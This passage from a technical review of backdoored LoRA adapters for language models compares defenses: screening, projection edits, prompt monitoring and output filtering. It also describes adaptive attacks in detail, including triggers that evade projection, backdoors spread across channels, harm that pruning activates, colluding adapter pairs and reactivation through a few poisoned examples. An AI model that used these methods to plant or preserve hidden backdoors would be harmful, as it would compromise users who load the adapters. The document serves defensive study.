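Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens. If 19 have a magnitude of 1 and one has a magnitude of 6, then m = 1.25 and the score is 10.5. If all 20 have a magnitude of 6, the score is 4.2. The formula thus scores a sharp spike higher than high activity throughout the prompt.

Before using the adapter, LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of adapted matrices whose scores vary least. It then standardizes and averages these matrices' scores for every new prompt and rejects the prompt if the average is far above the usual range.

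Obidov and Guo tested 75 backdoored adapters on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of 12,475 triggered prompts and accepted 96.6% of an equal number of clean ones. Detection depended on which matrices were monitored. Monitoring a random 5% of matrices caught only 54.9% of triggered prompts, and monitoring all matrices caught 81.2%.

LoRAScan reduced the average attack success rate from 97.4% to 1.5%, counting any rejected prompt as a failed attack. Fine-tuning on clean examples left the rate at 9.1%, and six other defenses that change the model or how it generates text left it at 91.2% on average. The comparison did not include the projection methods from earlier sections.

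LoRAScan's main drawback is that it rejected 3.4% of clean prompts, and 7.3% in the worst group of tests. Its threshold should reject only about 0.1% if clean scores follow a bell curve, so the test prompts evidently varied more than the 40 used for calibration. Specialized prompts could differ even more from general instructions, so a user should include examples of the adapter's advertised task in the calibration set. A user could also send rejected prompts to the base model, which would answer without the adapter's skill.

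The method needs access to A's output as the model runs, so it suits an adapter that the software keeps separate from the base model, not a merged model supplied without A and B. It also does not fix general safety problems. One of the tested models gave harmful answers to 24.7% of harmful requests that contained no trigger, and LoRAScan did not change that rate.

### How much damage does screening prevent?

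In an invented example, a company downloads 1,000 adapters, 10 of them poisoned. Its screen catches 90% of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It therefore flags nine poisoned adapters and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, and misses one poisoned adapter. The table assumes that editing a poisoned adapter always removes the backdoor.

| Policy | Clean adapters edited | Clean adapters rejected | Working backdoors |
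|---|---|---|---|
| Load everything | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Edit everything | 990 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen, then edit flagged adapters | About 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Screen, then reject flagged adapters | 0 | About 50 | 1 |

Screening spares about 940 clean adapters from editing but lets one working backdoor through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the backdoor could do. A company whose models can run shell commands might prefer to edit every adapter and accept weaker ones. A hobbyist generating stories might worry more about losing an adapter's style than about a backdoor.

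Only nine of the roughly 59 flagged adapters, or 15%, are poisoned, so a flag is a reason to investigate further, not proof of an attack. If one adapter in 10,000 were poisoned, the same screen would flag more than 500 clean adapters for each poisoned one.

The example also assumes a very good screen. If the scores of clean and poisoned adapters follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of poisoned adapters with a 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. At Z-PEFT's average AUC of 0.87 on unfamiliar attacks, a screen with the same false-alarm rate would catch about 48%. About five of the ten poisoned adapters would get through, which would strengthen the case for editing every adapter.

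### Editing, rejecting or monitoring

The table compares trigger-difference projection, rejection of the whole adapter, and LoRAScan.

| | Edit the adapter | Reject the adapter | Monitor prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before use | 4.8 seconds | None, or 531 seconds to train a replacement | 12 seconds |
| Added time per prompt | None | None | 30 milliseconds |
| Cost if the adapter is clean | Some skill, on every prompt | All of its skill | About 3% of prompts rejected |
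| Risk if it is poisoned | The backdoor may survive the edit | None from this adapter | About 1.5% of triggered prompts accepted |

The times are not directly comparable because Fu and Gao edited and retrained adapters for a half-billion-parameter model on a laptop, while Obidov and Guo ran much larger models on a server. The table still shows that editing takes time only once, whereas monitoring time grows with use. At 30 milliseconds each, checking 100,000 prompts takes 50 minutes of computation.

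Rejecting the untrusted adapter is the safest choice when the base model or a trusted adapter does the job nearly as well. Training a replacement is slow mainly because the user needs suitable data. Fu and Gao's training took 69 seconds with 100 examples instead of 1,000, but a small dataset may not teach the skill the user wanted from the original adapter.

Editing makes more sense when the user cannot replace the adapter and can test its advertised skill afterwards. Monitoring is better when the skill is fragile, because prompts that the monitor accepts get the same answers the unedited adapter would give.

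Users can also monitor the model's output. Fu and Gao built a filter that looks for patterns such as downloading a file and running it immediately. In a test with six ways of writing the command, including encoded text and numeric addresses, it blocked all 864 malicious answers and raised no false alarms on clean ones. A simpler filter that searched for known strings missed two of the six forms completely. Neither filter would catch a payload written as ordinary prose, such as a phishing message.

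Fu and Gao recommend screening adapters before editing them and filtering the output afterwards. Monitoring could also cover adapters that pass the screen. In the example above, if LoRAScan performed as it did in its tests, it would block more than 98% of triggered prompts to the poisoned adapter that the screen missed. But it would also reject about 3% of ordinary prompts to the 940 clean adapters that passed.

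## Do these defenses hold against attackers who anticipate them?

These defenses hold only partly, and few tests have been published. Projecting one direction out of each matrix stopped most of the attacks that Fu and Gao designed to get around it. But a backdoor triggered by sentence structure still worked on 54.2% of prompts, and on one model, Spark-X2.6-4B, the projection barely affected the backdoor. Removing six directions stopped every type of trigger they tried, but it also removed most of the adapter.

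### What an adaptive test requires

An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the adapter to survive it. Researchers testing against such an attacker must therefore give it full knowledge of the defense, including the default settings. The adapter must still perform its advertised task, because otherwise nobody would use it. Researchers should measure the attack success rate (ASR) after sanitizing, but an ASR of zero is evidence that the defense works only if the backdoor worked before sanitizing.

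Few of the main defenses have been tested against attackers who anticipate them. Phan and colleagues trained image-classifier backdoors against their own scaling defense, and Fu and Gao did something similar for trigger-difference projection. The results in earlier sections for Safe LoRA, OrthoPurify, NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch all come from attacks that were not designed to withstand those edits. Fu and Gao also say that the papers introducing the last three, and Li and Kim's paper on dual-end projection, report only the ASR immediately after the edit.

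### Several payloads, and projection during training

An attacker might try to give the backdoor more behaviors than one direction can encode. Fu and Gao trained an adapter with five triggers, each with its own payload. Projecting out one direction per matrix reduced its ASR on the 240-query test from 62.9% to zero.

They also applied the projection periodically while training a poisoned adapter, so that the backdoor would have to form in directions the defender does not alter. The finished adapter always responded to its exact trigger, but its ASR on the 240 queries was only 17.5%. Projection again reduced the ASR to zero.

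The sizes of the edits suggest that this training worked as intended, but not strongly enough. Projection shrank B by 21.6% in the five-trigger adapter and by 12.3% in the adapter trained against projection. The removed directions accounted for about 38% of B's squared size in the first adapter and 23% in the second. If all eight directions had been equally strong, each would have accounted for 12.5%, so the second adapter still had a dominant direction for the defender to remove.

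When Fu and Gao projected more often, every 30 training steps, the backdoor never formed. It also failed to form with ten conflicting payloads. Because the ASR was already zero before sanitizing, these results show that the attacks failed on their own, not that the defense stopped them. Both tests also used rank-8 adapters. Lelle found that backdoors succeed more often at higher ranks, so these attacks may be more likely to work with a rank-32 adapter.

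A third adapter had two unrelated payloads. One trigger produced a shell command 75% of the time, and the other always produced a phishing message in Chinese. Removing one output direction stopped both payloads, though one should have kept working if each had needed its own direction. Removing a second direction increased the reduction in B from 21.5% to 32.3% and brought no further benefit.

To explain this, Fu and Gao propose that both backdoors share a switch. They measure the trigger differences on the prompt, before the model has written any of the payload, so the main direction may represent the change from answering normally to reciting a fixed text. They note that this direction accounted for 81% of the squared size of the differences and the next for only 10%. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because multiplying by B concentrates differences in B's strongest direction whatever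 the prompts contain. The fact that both payloads stopped is better evidence.

### Triggers that are not suffixes

The defender's calibration prompts add polite phrases to the end of an instruction, so an attacker might avoid suffixes. Fu and Gao tested several alternatives on Qwen2.5-0.5B and calibrated with the polite phrases each time.

| Trigger | ASR, unedited | One direction removed | Six directions removed |
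|---|---|---|---|
| Comment at the end | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Five ordinary business phrases | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clause at the start or in the middle | 83.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Sentence built on a double negative | 100% | 54.2% | 0% |
| Two clauses together, 30 counterexamples per clause | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two clauses together, 90 counterexamples per clause | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The double-negative trigger was the hardest to stop, although the projection found B's strongest direction just as accurately as it had for the comment trigger (median cosine 0.93, compared with 0.92). The backdoor survived because much of it lay outside that direction. Fu and Gao suggest that a trigger involving the whole sentence spreads over several rank channels.

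The last two rows are weaker evidence about combined conditions than they appear. The payload was supposed to appear only when a prompt contained both clauses, and the counterexamples were harmless prompts containing just one. With 30 counterexamples per clause, the model still produced the payload 91.7% of the time when the prompt contained only the second clause, so it had mostly learned an ordinary suffix trigger. With 90, it did not produce the payload for either clause alone, but it produced it for the pair only a quarter of the time, which left little for the defense to remove.

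The samples also appear to be small. A rate of 54.2% matches 13 successes out of 24. If each test had 24 prompts, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

Removing six directions is a much larger edit. It projects on both the output and input sides and leaves at most two of the adapter's eight directions. On the main poisoned adapter, it shrank the update to 29% of its original size. Perplexity was then 24.1, close to the base model's 24.6, which suggests that little of the adapter's effect remained. Fu and Gao did not test this edit on the adapter that begins answers with a heading, so it is unclear how much it would harm a useful skill.

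### Why projection failed on Spark-X2.6-4B

Fu and Gao poisoned an adapter for Spark-X2.6-4B without trying to defeat the projection, but the projection still failed. The attack success rate on the 240 queries went from 17.5% to 16.2%, and the exact training trigger worked every time before and after the projection.

They ruled out three explanations. Setting B to zero stopped the attack, so the backdoor was in the adapter, not the base model. The trigger differences were about as consistent as on Qwen2.5-0.5B, so a noisy estimate of the direction was not the cause. The choice of adapted matrices was not the cause either, because projection still worked on a Qwen adapter that changed only the MLP blocks.

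They then multiplied every B matrix by the same factor, which weakens all eight channels equally:

| Factor applied to B | ASR, main trigger | ASR, second trigger | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (unedited) | 100% | 41.7% | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 41.7% | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 91.7% | 25.0% | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 0% | 1.37 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 2.90 |

Fu and Gao conclude that the backdoor was spread redundantly over all eight channels, and the scaling results are consistent with this. If each channel carried an equal share of the payload, removing one would leave seven-eighths of it, about the same as multiplying B by 0.88. In the table, the main trigger still worked every time when B was multiplied by 0.9, and almost every time at 0.7.

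The scaling test alone doesn't prove that the backdoor was evenly spread, because a very strong backdoor in a few directions would also survive mild scaling, though not the removal of those directions. A more direct test would remove two directions, then three, and so on. If each direction carries an equal share of the payload, removing six would leave a quarter of it, slightly less than the 0.3 at which the attack stopped. Fu and Gao tested the six-direction edit on Qwen and InternLM models but not on Spark.

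A defender can scale an adapter down without knowing anything about the backdoor, but must know the trigger to choose the scaling factor. Scaling also weakens the useful skill by the same proportion. Perplexity rose from 1.15 to 1.75 at a factor of 0.3, and Fu and Gao do not separately report how well the scaled adapter performed its task.

### Backdoors entangled with the task

An attacker may be able to defeat these defenses with a backdoor that can't be removed without ruining the adapter, because its payload uses the same directions as the advertised skill. This happens in Case B from the earlier sections, where projecting out the payload halves the task output.

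The closest experiment to such an attack is Fu and Gao's test of an adapter that adds a useful fixed heading to its answers. The main direction of the trigger differences accounted for 86% of their squared size and overlapped with the model's representation of the heading. Projection still stopped the attack, but the overlap caused some answers to lose their heading. An attacker who deliberately maximized the overlap might make projection do more damage to useful behavior.

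In the main version of the causal-guided attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker merges a heavily poisoned adapter into someone else's clean one. The attacker first measures how much each rank channel affects the clean adapter's output, then puts less of the poisoned adapter into the channels that matter most. This protects the advertised skill and keeps the backdoor from firing by accident. Chen and colleagues also tested the reverse, putting more of the poisoned adapter into those channels.

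The table compares the two versions on four public adapters. Each cell lists the main version first. A false trigger is a payload that appears when the full trigger is absent, for example on a prompt about a different politician. Each adapter has a different measure for its task score.

| Adapter | ASR | False triggers | Task score | Task score, clean adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 82.4% / 96.0% | 6.8% / 23.0% | 95.4 / 92.3 | 93.1 |
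| Chatbot | 78.2% / 93.9% | 34.5% / 74.9% | 81.6 / 71.5 | 83.0 |
| Personal-data masking | 76.6% / 86.9% | 18.2% / 62.1% | 96.3 / 93.1 | 95.7 |
| Medical questions | 67.1% / 85.9% | 33.8% / 60.1% | 64.3 / 61.8 | 64.9 |

Putting the backdoor in task-critical channels made it more reliable, but it also fired by accident far more often and reduced the task score on all four adapters, so a user would be more likely to notice it.

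Chen and colleagues tested their attack against detectors, but not against pruning or projection. PEFTGuard, which classifies adapters by their weights, labeled every adapter clean, including the poisoned ones. The attack may be stealthy, or the detector may not have worked on these models at all. LLMScan, which measures how changes inside the model affect its output, flagged 72% and 89% of poisoned adapters when the trigger was a fixed sentence, but only 22% and 25% when it was a topic. A user who relied on either detector to decide which adapters to sanitize would load most of the topic-triggered ones unedited.

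Even if the attack evades a detector, it may not survive sanitizing. Its main version puts the most poison in the channels that the task needs least, which a defender who prunes unimportant channels would delete first. Hiding from a detector could therefore make the backdoor easier to prune. The reverse version, which puts the most poison in the channels that the task needs most, would be harder to prune without harming the task.

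### Behavior that appears only after the edit

Editing a model's weights, which all the defenses in the earlier sections use to remove behavior, can also switch harmful behavior on. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* for pruning that makes a language model smaller by setting individual weights to zero. The attacker predicts which weights a user's software will remove, puts the harmful behavior in weights that will probably survive, and uses the weights likely to be removed to cancel it. The published model seems safe until the user prunes it.

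Common pruning methods largely rank the same weights as least important, which helps an attacker predict which ones will be removed. In most tests, pruning removed more than 99% of the weights that had been canceling the malicious behavior. An attacked Qwen2.5-7B model gave harmful answers to 9.3% of harmful requests before pruning and between 50.7% and 95.7% afterwards, depending on the pruning method. The original model's rate was 7.7% before pruning and never rose above 29% afterwards. Other payloads were less reliable. An attack on Llama-3.1-8B that inserted a brand name into answers worked 98.8% of the time under one pruning setting but 4.7% under another.

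Egashira and colleagues attacked complete models whose users pruned them to save memory, and did not test the sanitizing of LoRA adapters. But the same kind of cancellation can occur in an adapter. In case B, the two singular directions' outputs along e₂ canceled until the stronger direction was deleted, which left an unwanted output on ordinary prompts. A partial edit can also make an existing backdoor activate more readily. When Fu and Gao projected only the early or middle layers of a poisoned adapter, the payload appeared on more of the prompts without a trigger than before the edit.

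An attacker who wanted this effect would have to predict the defender's edit. Trigger-difference projection is fairly predictable, because the direction it finds is close to B's strongest direction whichever suffixes the defender uses. But the pruning attack needs no trigger once the user has edited the model, so testing the edited model on ordinary harmful requests would expose a jailbreak of this kind. A defender should therefore repeat every safety test after sanitizing, even if the adapter passed them all before.

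Repairing the damage is harder without knowing what it is. Egashira and colleagues fine-tuned a pruned model on general instructions, and the jailbreak remained. When they mixed in examples of refusals, the jailbreak nearly disappeared after five training steps. Using refusal examples to decide which weights to prune lowered the rate of harmful answers on Qwen from 86.7% to 3.7% with one pruning method, but only from 93.0% to 90.3% with another.

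Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, can also change how often a backdoor fires. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Fu and Gao's backdoor fired about five times as often on the 240 queries at 4-bit precision as at 16-bit. They compare this with AgentQ (2026), an attack on AI agents in which quantization activates the backdoor. Projection still reduced the ASR to zero at both precisions. A tester who used only the 16-bit model would have underestimated the backdoor, which is a reason to test at the precision the user will run.

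### Adapters that are harmful only together

Users often combine adapters by adding their updates, for example to get both a writing style and a skill. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes pairs of adapters that each seem safe but together make a model comply with harmful requests. Loading both adapters takes the place of a trigger. During training, the attacker rewards each adapter for refusing when it is alone and the pair for complying.

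The experiments paired an adapter for Shakespearean style with one for math problems. On Qwen2.5-7B, neither adapter alone produced harmful answers to a standard set of harmful requests. With both loaded, one safety classifier flagged every answer as harmful and another flagged 91.1%. On Llama-3-8B, the rate for the pair reached 98.2%. The rate was lower on a second set of requests that the attacker had not used in training. Each adapter also improved its advertised skill, and combining either one with an unrelated coding adapter did not produce the effect.

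*Colluding LoRA* cites similar earlier composite attacks, BadMerging (2024) and MergeBackdoor (2025), in which merged models carry a hidden backdoor, but those attacks generally need a trigger in the prompt.

The paper partially tests sanitizing. It computes Safe LoRA's similarity scores for the single adapters, and most fall between those of a benign adapter and a harmful one, without a clear gap, so it would be hard to set a threshold that selects the right matrices. The paper does not report how often the pair complied after Safe LoRA edited it.

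Applying the similarity test to the combined update might work better. Suppose two adapters' updates each have a useful part of size 2 inside the safety-aligned subspace and a harmful part of size 1 outside it. If the harmful parts are identical and the useful parts are perpendicular, the harmful part accounts for 20% of each update's squared size but 33% of the sum's, because only the harmful parts reinforce each other fully. With a true projector, the similarity falls from 0.89 to 0.82, which is a clearer signal but still far above Safe LoRA's default threshold of 0.5.

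Combining the updates before checking them is practical for a user who loads two adapters, since there is only one pair to check and the sum of two rank-32 updates is another update with a rank of at most 64. A public hub with 10,000 adapters for the same base model would have to check about 50 million pairs.

### What each attack costs the attacker

Each attack works by breaking a different assumption, and most of them make the attacker give something up.

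| Attack | Assumption it breaks | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger based on sentence structure | The backdoor lies mainly in B's strongest direction | Ordinary users may write such sentences and expose the backdoor |
| Backdoor spread over all channels | Removing one direction is enough | None evident on Spark; on Qwen, training against the projection weakened the backdoor without saving it |
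| Backdoor in task-critical channels | A defender can remove the payload and keep the skill | More false triggers and a weaker skill |
| Behavior activated by the edit | Editing can only remove behavior | The attacker must predict the edit, and safety tests afterwards may reveal the harm |
| Colluding adapters | A defender can judge each adapter separately | The victim must load the whole set |

The spread-out backdoor is the most worrying for one-direction projection because it appeared on Spark without special effort. It is not known whether an attacker can produce it deliberately on other models. In their attempts, Fu and Gao used the projection during training but did not train an adapter specifically to spread its backdoor evenly.

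Less conspicuous triggers can also make an attack less reliable. When Lelle replaced a trigger containing the rare term "RFC" with a longer one made mostly of common words, the average ASR fell from 100% to 79.4% with the same number of poisoned examples. More generally, *JailbreakLoRA* notes that training for an attack and training for useful skills tend to interfere with each other.

But an attacker may not have to repeat this work for every adapter. *LoRATK* reports that an attacker can train one backdoor adapter and merge it into many task adapters without further training, keeping both the backdoor and the useful skills. If a backdoor built to survive a particular edit can be merged in the same way, the attacker could design it once and reuse it in every adapter they publish. However, merging changes the directions and strengths of the combined update, so the backdoor might lose the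 structure that protected it.

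## Can a removed backdoor be restored by further training?

Further training can quickly restore a backdoor if the new data is poisoned. After Fu and Gao sanitized a poisoned adapter with one-direction projection, one pass over five poisoned examples raised the attack success rate from zero to 100%. The untouched base model stayed at zero after the same pass but reached 100% after a second, so starting from the sanitized adapter saved an attacker only one pass. There is much less evidence on whether clean fine-tuning can revive a backdoor.

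### Five poisoned examples and a fresh adapter

The reactivation test has three steps:

1. Merge the sanitized adapter into the base model.
2. Attach a fresh rank-8 adapter.
3. Train the fresh adapter on five poisoned examples for four epochs, which are full passes over the examples, and measure the ASR after each epoch.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, mostly on 12 prompts. The last column is the average training loss during the first epoch, which is lower when the model already gives the poisoned answers a high probability.

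| Starting model | ASR at start | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | First-epoch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-direction projection | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Dual-end projection, singular directions | 0% | 97.2% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Dual-end projection, trigger differences | 0% | 91.7% | 100% | 0.48 |
| Base model, no adapter | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Poisoned adapter with B set to zero | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
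| Clean adapter, 1,000 examples | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.02 |

After one epoch of training, the ASR also returned to between 91.7% and 100% for every pruning method that Fu and Gao tried, and for their variants of NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch. It still reached 91.7% when they stored the projected B matrices with only two bits per number. They repeated the main comparison on their three-trigger adapter with 50 prompts and three random seeds, and again found an ASR of 100% for projection and 0% for the base model.

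The gap was smaller for the adapter whose payload was a phishing message in Chinese. After one epoch, the sanitized version produced the message in 100% of its answers, compared with a quarter for the base model.

### Suppression and erasure

Fu and Gao use these results to distinguish suppression from erasure. A suppressed backdoor no longer fires in the current model. Before calling a backdoor erased, a defender would also want the model to be no easier to poison again than one that never had the backdoor.

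Researchers who study unlearning (making a model lose specific knowledge) use a similar standard. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) fine-tunes an edited model and a model retrained without the forgotten facts in the same way, then compares them. In the table above, the base model takes the place of the retrained model. One-direction projection clearly fails this test, and setting B to zero passes it by discarding the whole adapter.

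Backdoors have been erased from image classifiers while keeping the models useful. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained backdoored classifiers on triggered images with the correct labels. The attack success rate stayed low even after they briefly trained the repaired models on poisoned images. However, most defenders can't use this repair because it requires the trigger.

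The five poisoned examples also contain the payload, so they can teach it to any model. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tests unlearning more strictly by retraining on text that covers the forgotten topic but leaves out direct answers to the test questions. Any answers that return must then come from something left in the model. A researcher could run a comparable test on an adapter with three triggers by retraining it on one trigger and checking whether the other two payloads return.

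### How training can rebuild the erased direction

Suppose a user keeps training the sanitized A and B without merging them. Let a = Az be the numbers that A produces for an input z, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for B is then βgaᵀ, averaged over the training examples. Its part along the erased output direction u is

β(uᵀg)aᵀ.

Projection removed u from B but left A unchanged, so a still responds to the trigger. The model no longer produces the payload, so g usually has a component along u, and one training step then gives B a component along u again.

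For example, a rank-1 adapter that contains only the backdoor 3·e₂f₂ᵀ can be stored as B = 3e₂ and A = f₂ᵀ, with β = 1. Projecting out e₂ sets B to zero but leaves A unchanged, so A still produces 1 when a poisoned training example contains the trigger input f₂. If the loss falls fastest when the output moves along e₂, a small training step makes B a small multiple of e₂. The trigger then produces some of the payload again, while an ordinary input f₁ still produces nothing because A gives 0 for it. Training did not have to relearn how to recognize the trigger, whereas a fresh adapter with random numbers in A would respond to both inputs and would have to learn to distinguish them.

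Fu and Gao found a nonzero gradient along u in all 168 matrices, but this means little by itself because an exact zero would be a coincidence. The share of the gradient that lies along u is better evidence. It averaged 3.5% of the gradient's squared size, about 12 times the share expected for a random direction, which is about 0.28% when averaged over the model's actual output lengths. Fu and Gao report a ratio of 31 because they assume that every matrix has 896 outputs.

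This argument does not explain the table, however, because merging replaces B and A with their product. The row with B set to zero confirms this, since that adapter kept the poisoned A but gave no head start after merging.

In the merged test, the head start comes from what remains of ΔW. One-direction projection left the trigger differences at 58% of their original size. For example, if the payload requires a signal of strength 4 and what remains of ΔW supplies 3, the fresh adapter only has to supply 1.

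### How much of the trigger response has to go?

Fu and Gao tested this explanation by removing one more output direction and one more input direction in each of six rounds. They kept every new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones so that no round repeated earlier work.

| Rounds | Trigger response left | Update size left | ASR after 1 epoch | First-epoch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 79% | 100% | 0.42 |
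| 2 | 36.6% | 67% | 100% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 57% | 75.0% | 1.24 |
| 4 | 22.7% | 49% | 41.7% | 1.56 |
| 5 | 16.9% | 40% | 8.3% | 1.77 |
| 6 | 12.4% | 32% | 0% | 1.98 |

The head start shrinks as the trigger response shrinks, while the ASR after two epochs stays at 100% throughout. But the whole update also shrinks, so the table alone cannot show whether the smaller head start comes from the weaker trigger response or from the smaller update.

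In a control experiment, Fu and Gao scrambled the output directions of the poisoned adapter's B matrices without changing the size of the update. After one epoch of further training, the attack success rate (ASR) was zero and the loss was about the same as the base model's. A large update therefore doesn't make the backdoor faster to restore unless its directions still carry the trigger response. They also added random noise to the poisoned adapter until it was 2.3 times as large, and its ASR was 100% after one epoch. This second control is less informative because they had not removed the backdoor from that adapter.

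Editing the input side as well as the output side made little difference. Five rounds on the output side alone left 18.0% of the trigger response and an ASR of 16.7%, compared with 16.9% and 8.3% for five rounds on both sides. The difference in ASR is one success in 12 prompts. Input-side edits might matter more when a user continues training A and B without merging them, but the reactivation rates all come from merged models.

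Unlearning research offers another reason why removing only the strongest direction is fragile. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that further training easily reverses changes along the dominant components of a model's internal representations but leaves changes along minor components largely intact.

### Why a clean adapter resists longer

The clean adapter in the first table resisted the poisoned training better than the base model, with an ASR of 41.7% after two epochs. Its earlier training on short, correct commands had made the malicious answers less likely at the start. A third epoch still raised the ASR to 100%.

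This adapter's update was also 2.3 times as large as the poisoned one's, so its size might have been responsible. To check, Fu and Gao multiplied each of its B matrices by a random rotation Q. The rotation preserves the update's size and singular values but randomizes the directions of its outputs. The ASR after two epochs rose to 100%, and the first-epoch loss fell from 3.02 to 2.31, close to the base model's 2.27.

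The explanation uses a first-order estimate of the loss on the poisoned examples, L:

L(W + ΔW) ≈ L(W) + ⟨G, ΔW⟩.

G is the gradient of that loss at the base weights, and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A clean adapter that makes the payload less likely has a positive bracket. After a random rotation, Q and −Q are equally likely, so the bracket averages to zero. The resistance therefore came from what the adapter had learned.

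Deleting directions from an adapter can remove a head start in relearning the backdoor, but deleting all of them leaves the base model, which learned the backdoor in two epochs. A defender who wants a model that resists retraining better than the base model does has to add something as well as delete.

### Removing six directions and filling the gap

Fu and Gao propose two repairs based on these findings. Dual-subspace erasure is the six-direction edit from the adaptive-attack tests. It replaces the six rounds with a single calculation:

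1. Run the same prompts as for one-direction projection, and record how the suffixes change both the r numbers that A produces and the adapter's output.
2. Find the six directions along which each of these varies most.
3. Project the six output directions out of B, and the matching six input directions out of A.

The anchored version keeps the two remaining directions and fills the other six from a clean reference adapter. It first removes the part of the reference's output that lies along the two kept directions, then adds the six strongest singular directions of the result to the sanitized update.

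The table compares both repairs with the clean references alone, using 50 prompts and three random seeds for the ASRs. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | ASR after 1 epoch | ASR after 2 epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 100% | 24.6 |
| Dual-subspace erasure | 0% | 100% | 24.1 |
| Anchored, reference with 1,000 examples | 1.3% | 43.3% | 6.5 |
| That reference alone | 0% | 42.0% | 6.1 |
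| Anchored, reference with 100 examples | 5.3% | 81.3% | 6.9 |
| That reference alone | 6.7% | 76.0% | 6.7 |

Dual-subspace erasure lowered the ASR after one epoch to the base model's level. The first-epoch loss was 1.98, slightly below the base model's 2.27, so a small head start may remain. The method also worked on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but not on InternLM2.5-1.8B, where the ASR still reached 100% after one epoch. Fu and Gao attribute this to InternLM's attention layers, which combine three functions in one adapted matrix. They don't report the ASR of the untouched InternLM model after the same training, so the 100% could be partly because InternLM learns the payload quickly.

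The anchored version delayed reactivation further, but not for every trigger. On the 12-prompt test, the ASR after two epochs was 25% for the comment trigger and 50% for business phrases and for clauses placed early in the prompt. It was 100% for the double-negative sentence and for the triggers that combined two clauses.

### How much of the downloaded adapter is left?

Very little of the anchored adapter comes from the download. The sanitized download has a size of 1.28, compared with 9.89 for the combined update. Since its outputs are perpendicular to those of the rest of the update, it accounts for only 1.7% of the total squared size. With the smaller reference, it accounts for about 9%.

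The drop in perplexity from 24.1 to 6.5 appears to come from the reference adapter's skill. If the figures use the same reference answers, each clean reference has slightly lower perplexity alone than when combined with the sanitized download. Each reference alone also resists the second epoch of poisoning at least as well as the combination does. By these measures, a user would do better to load the reference and discard the download.

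Anchoring could still make sense for a hub that trains one general reference and reuses it to repair many specialized adapters. Each adapter's special skill would then have to survive in the two retained directions. Fu and Gao could test this with their adapter that begins answers with a fixed heading. They could anchor it to a reference that never learned the heading and count how many answers still include the heading.

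### When does the head start matter?

If a user loads a sanitized adapter and never trains the model again, an attacker cannot reactivate the backdoor this way. Suppression may then be enough, provided it covers the triggers the attacker will actually use. An outsider who obtains the weights could restore the backdoor, but could poison a clean model almost as easily. In the main test, restoring the backdoor took one fewer pass over five examples than poisoning a clean model.

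The risk is greater for a company that keeps training its model on outside data, such as customer conversations. An attacker who knows the old trigger might add a few poisoned examples to that data. If there are too few to corrupt a clean model but enough to revive a suppressed backdoor, the attack succeeds only if sanitization left part of the backdoor behind. With many more examples, the attack would work even if sanitization had removed the backdoor completely.

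The five-example test does not show how wide that range is, because it trains only on poisoned data. Min and colleagues tested image classifiers under more realistic conditions. They trained each repaired model for five epochs on 1,000 mostly clean images, using less than 1% of the number of poisoned images in the original attack. Models repaired with two of the best defenses returned to average ASRs of about 82% and 85%, while ASRs stayed low for models that had never had a backdoor.

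How easily further training restores a backdoor can depend heavily on the defense that removed it. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that almost every defense it tested made the same backdoor easier to plant again. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three epochs of training produced an attack success rate of 76.3% after one defense but only 2.3% after another.

Yang and colleagues tested reactivation by retraining their sanitized vision-language models on 10 to 500 poisoned samples, contrary to Fu and Gao's claim that earlier papers had not tested it. Models repaired by pruning regained a high ASR with as few as 50 samples, while the ASR rose much more slowly in models repaired by OrthoPurify. They did not include a model that never had the backdoor, so the results do not show whether models repaired by OrthoPurify still relearn the backdoor faster than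 a clean model would learn it.

An attacker may also exploit what remains of a removed backdoor without any training. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) modifies the original trigger until it works on the defended model. Min and colleagues similarly added small changes to triggered images, but their first version also fooled clean models, so they had to adjust the method to distinguish a revived backdoor from an ordinary adversarial image. Both attacks target image classifiers, whose inputs an attacker can change in tiny steps. Text offers less room for such changes.

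### Can clean fine-tuning bring a backdoor back?

The most direct evidence comes from image classifiers and suggests that further training restores little of a removed backdoor. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* (2024), a defense that reset part of each network reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of four attacks to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning then restored accuracy from about 82% to 91%, and the ASR rose to between 1.7% and 7.6%. Some of that increase could be ordinary misclassification.

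Unlearning research gives more reason for concern. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how language models can recover supposedly forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that does not contain it. In *BLUR* (2025), recovery was stronger when the new data overlapped more with the unlearned material. By analogy, further training on system administration might restore a shell-command payload more readily than training on recipes.

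*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests why unrelated data can have this effect. Erasure often leaves the weights close to their earlier values, so even a small change may undo it. Projecting out one direction also leaves most of an adapter's update in place. But a backdoor links a trigger to a particular response, and clean examples contain neither, so this explanation may not apply to backdoors.

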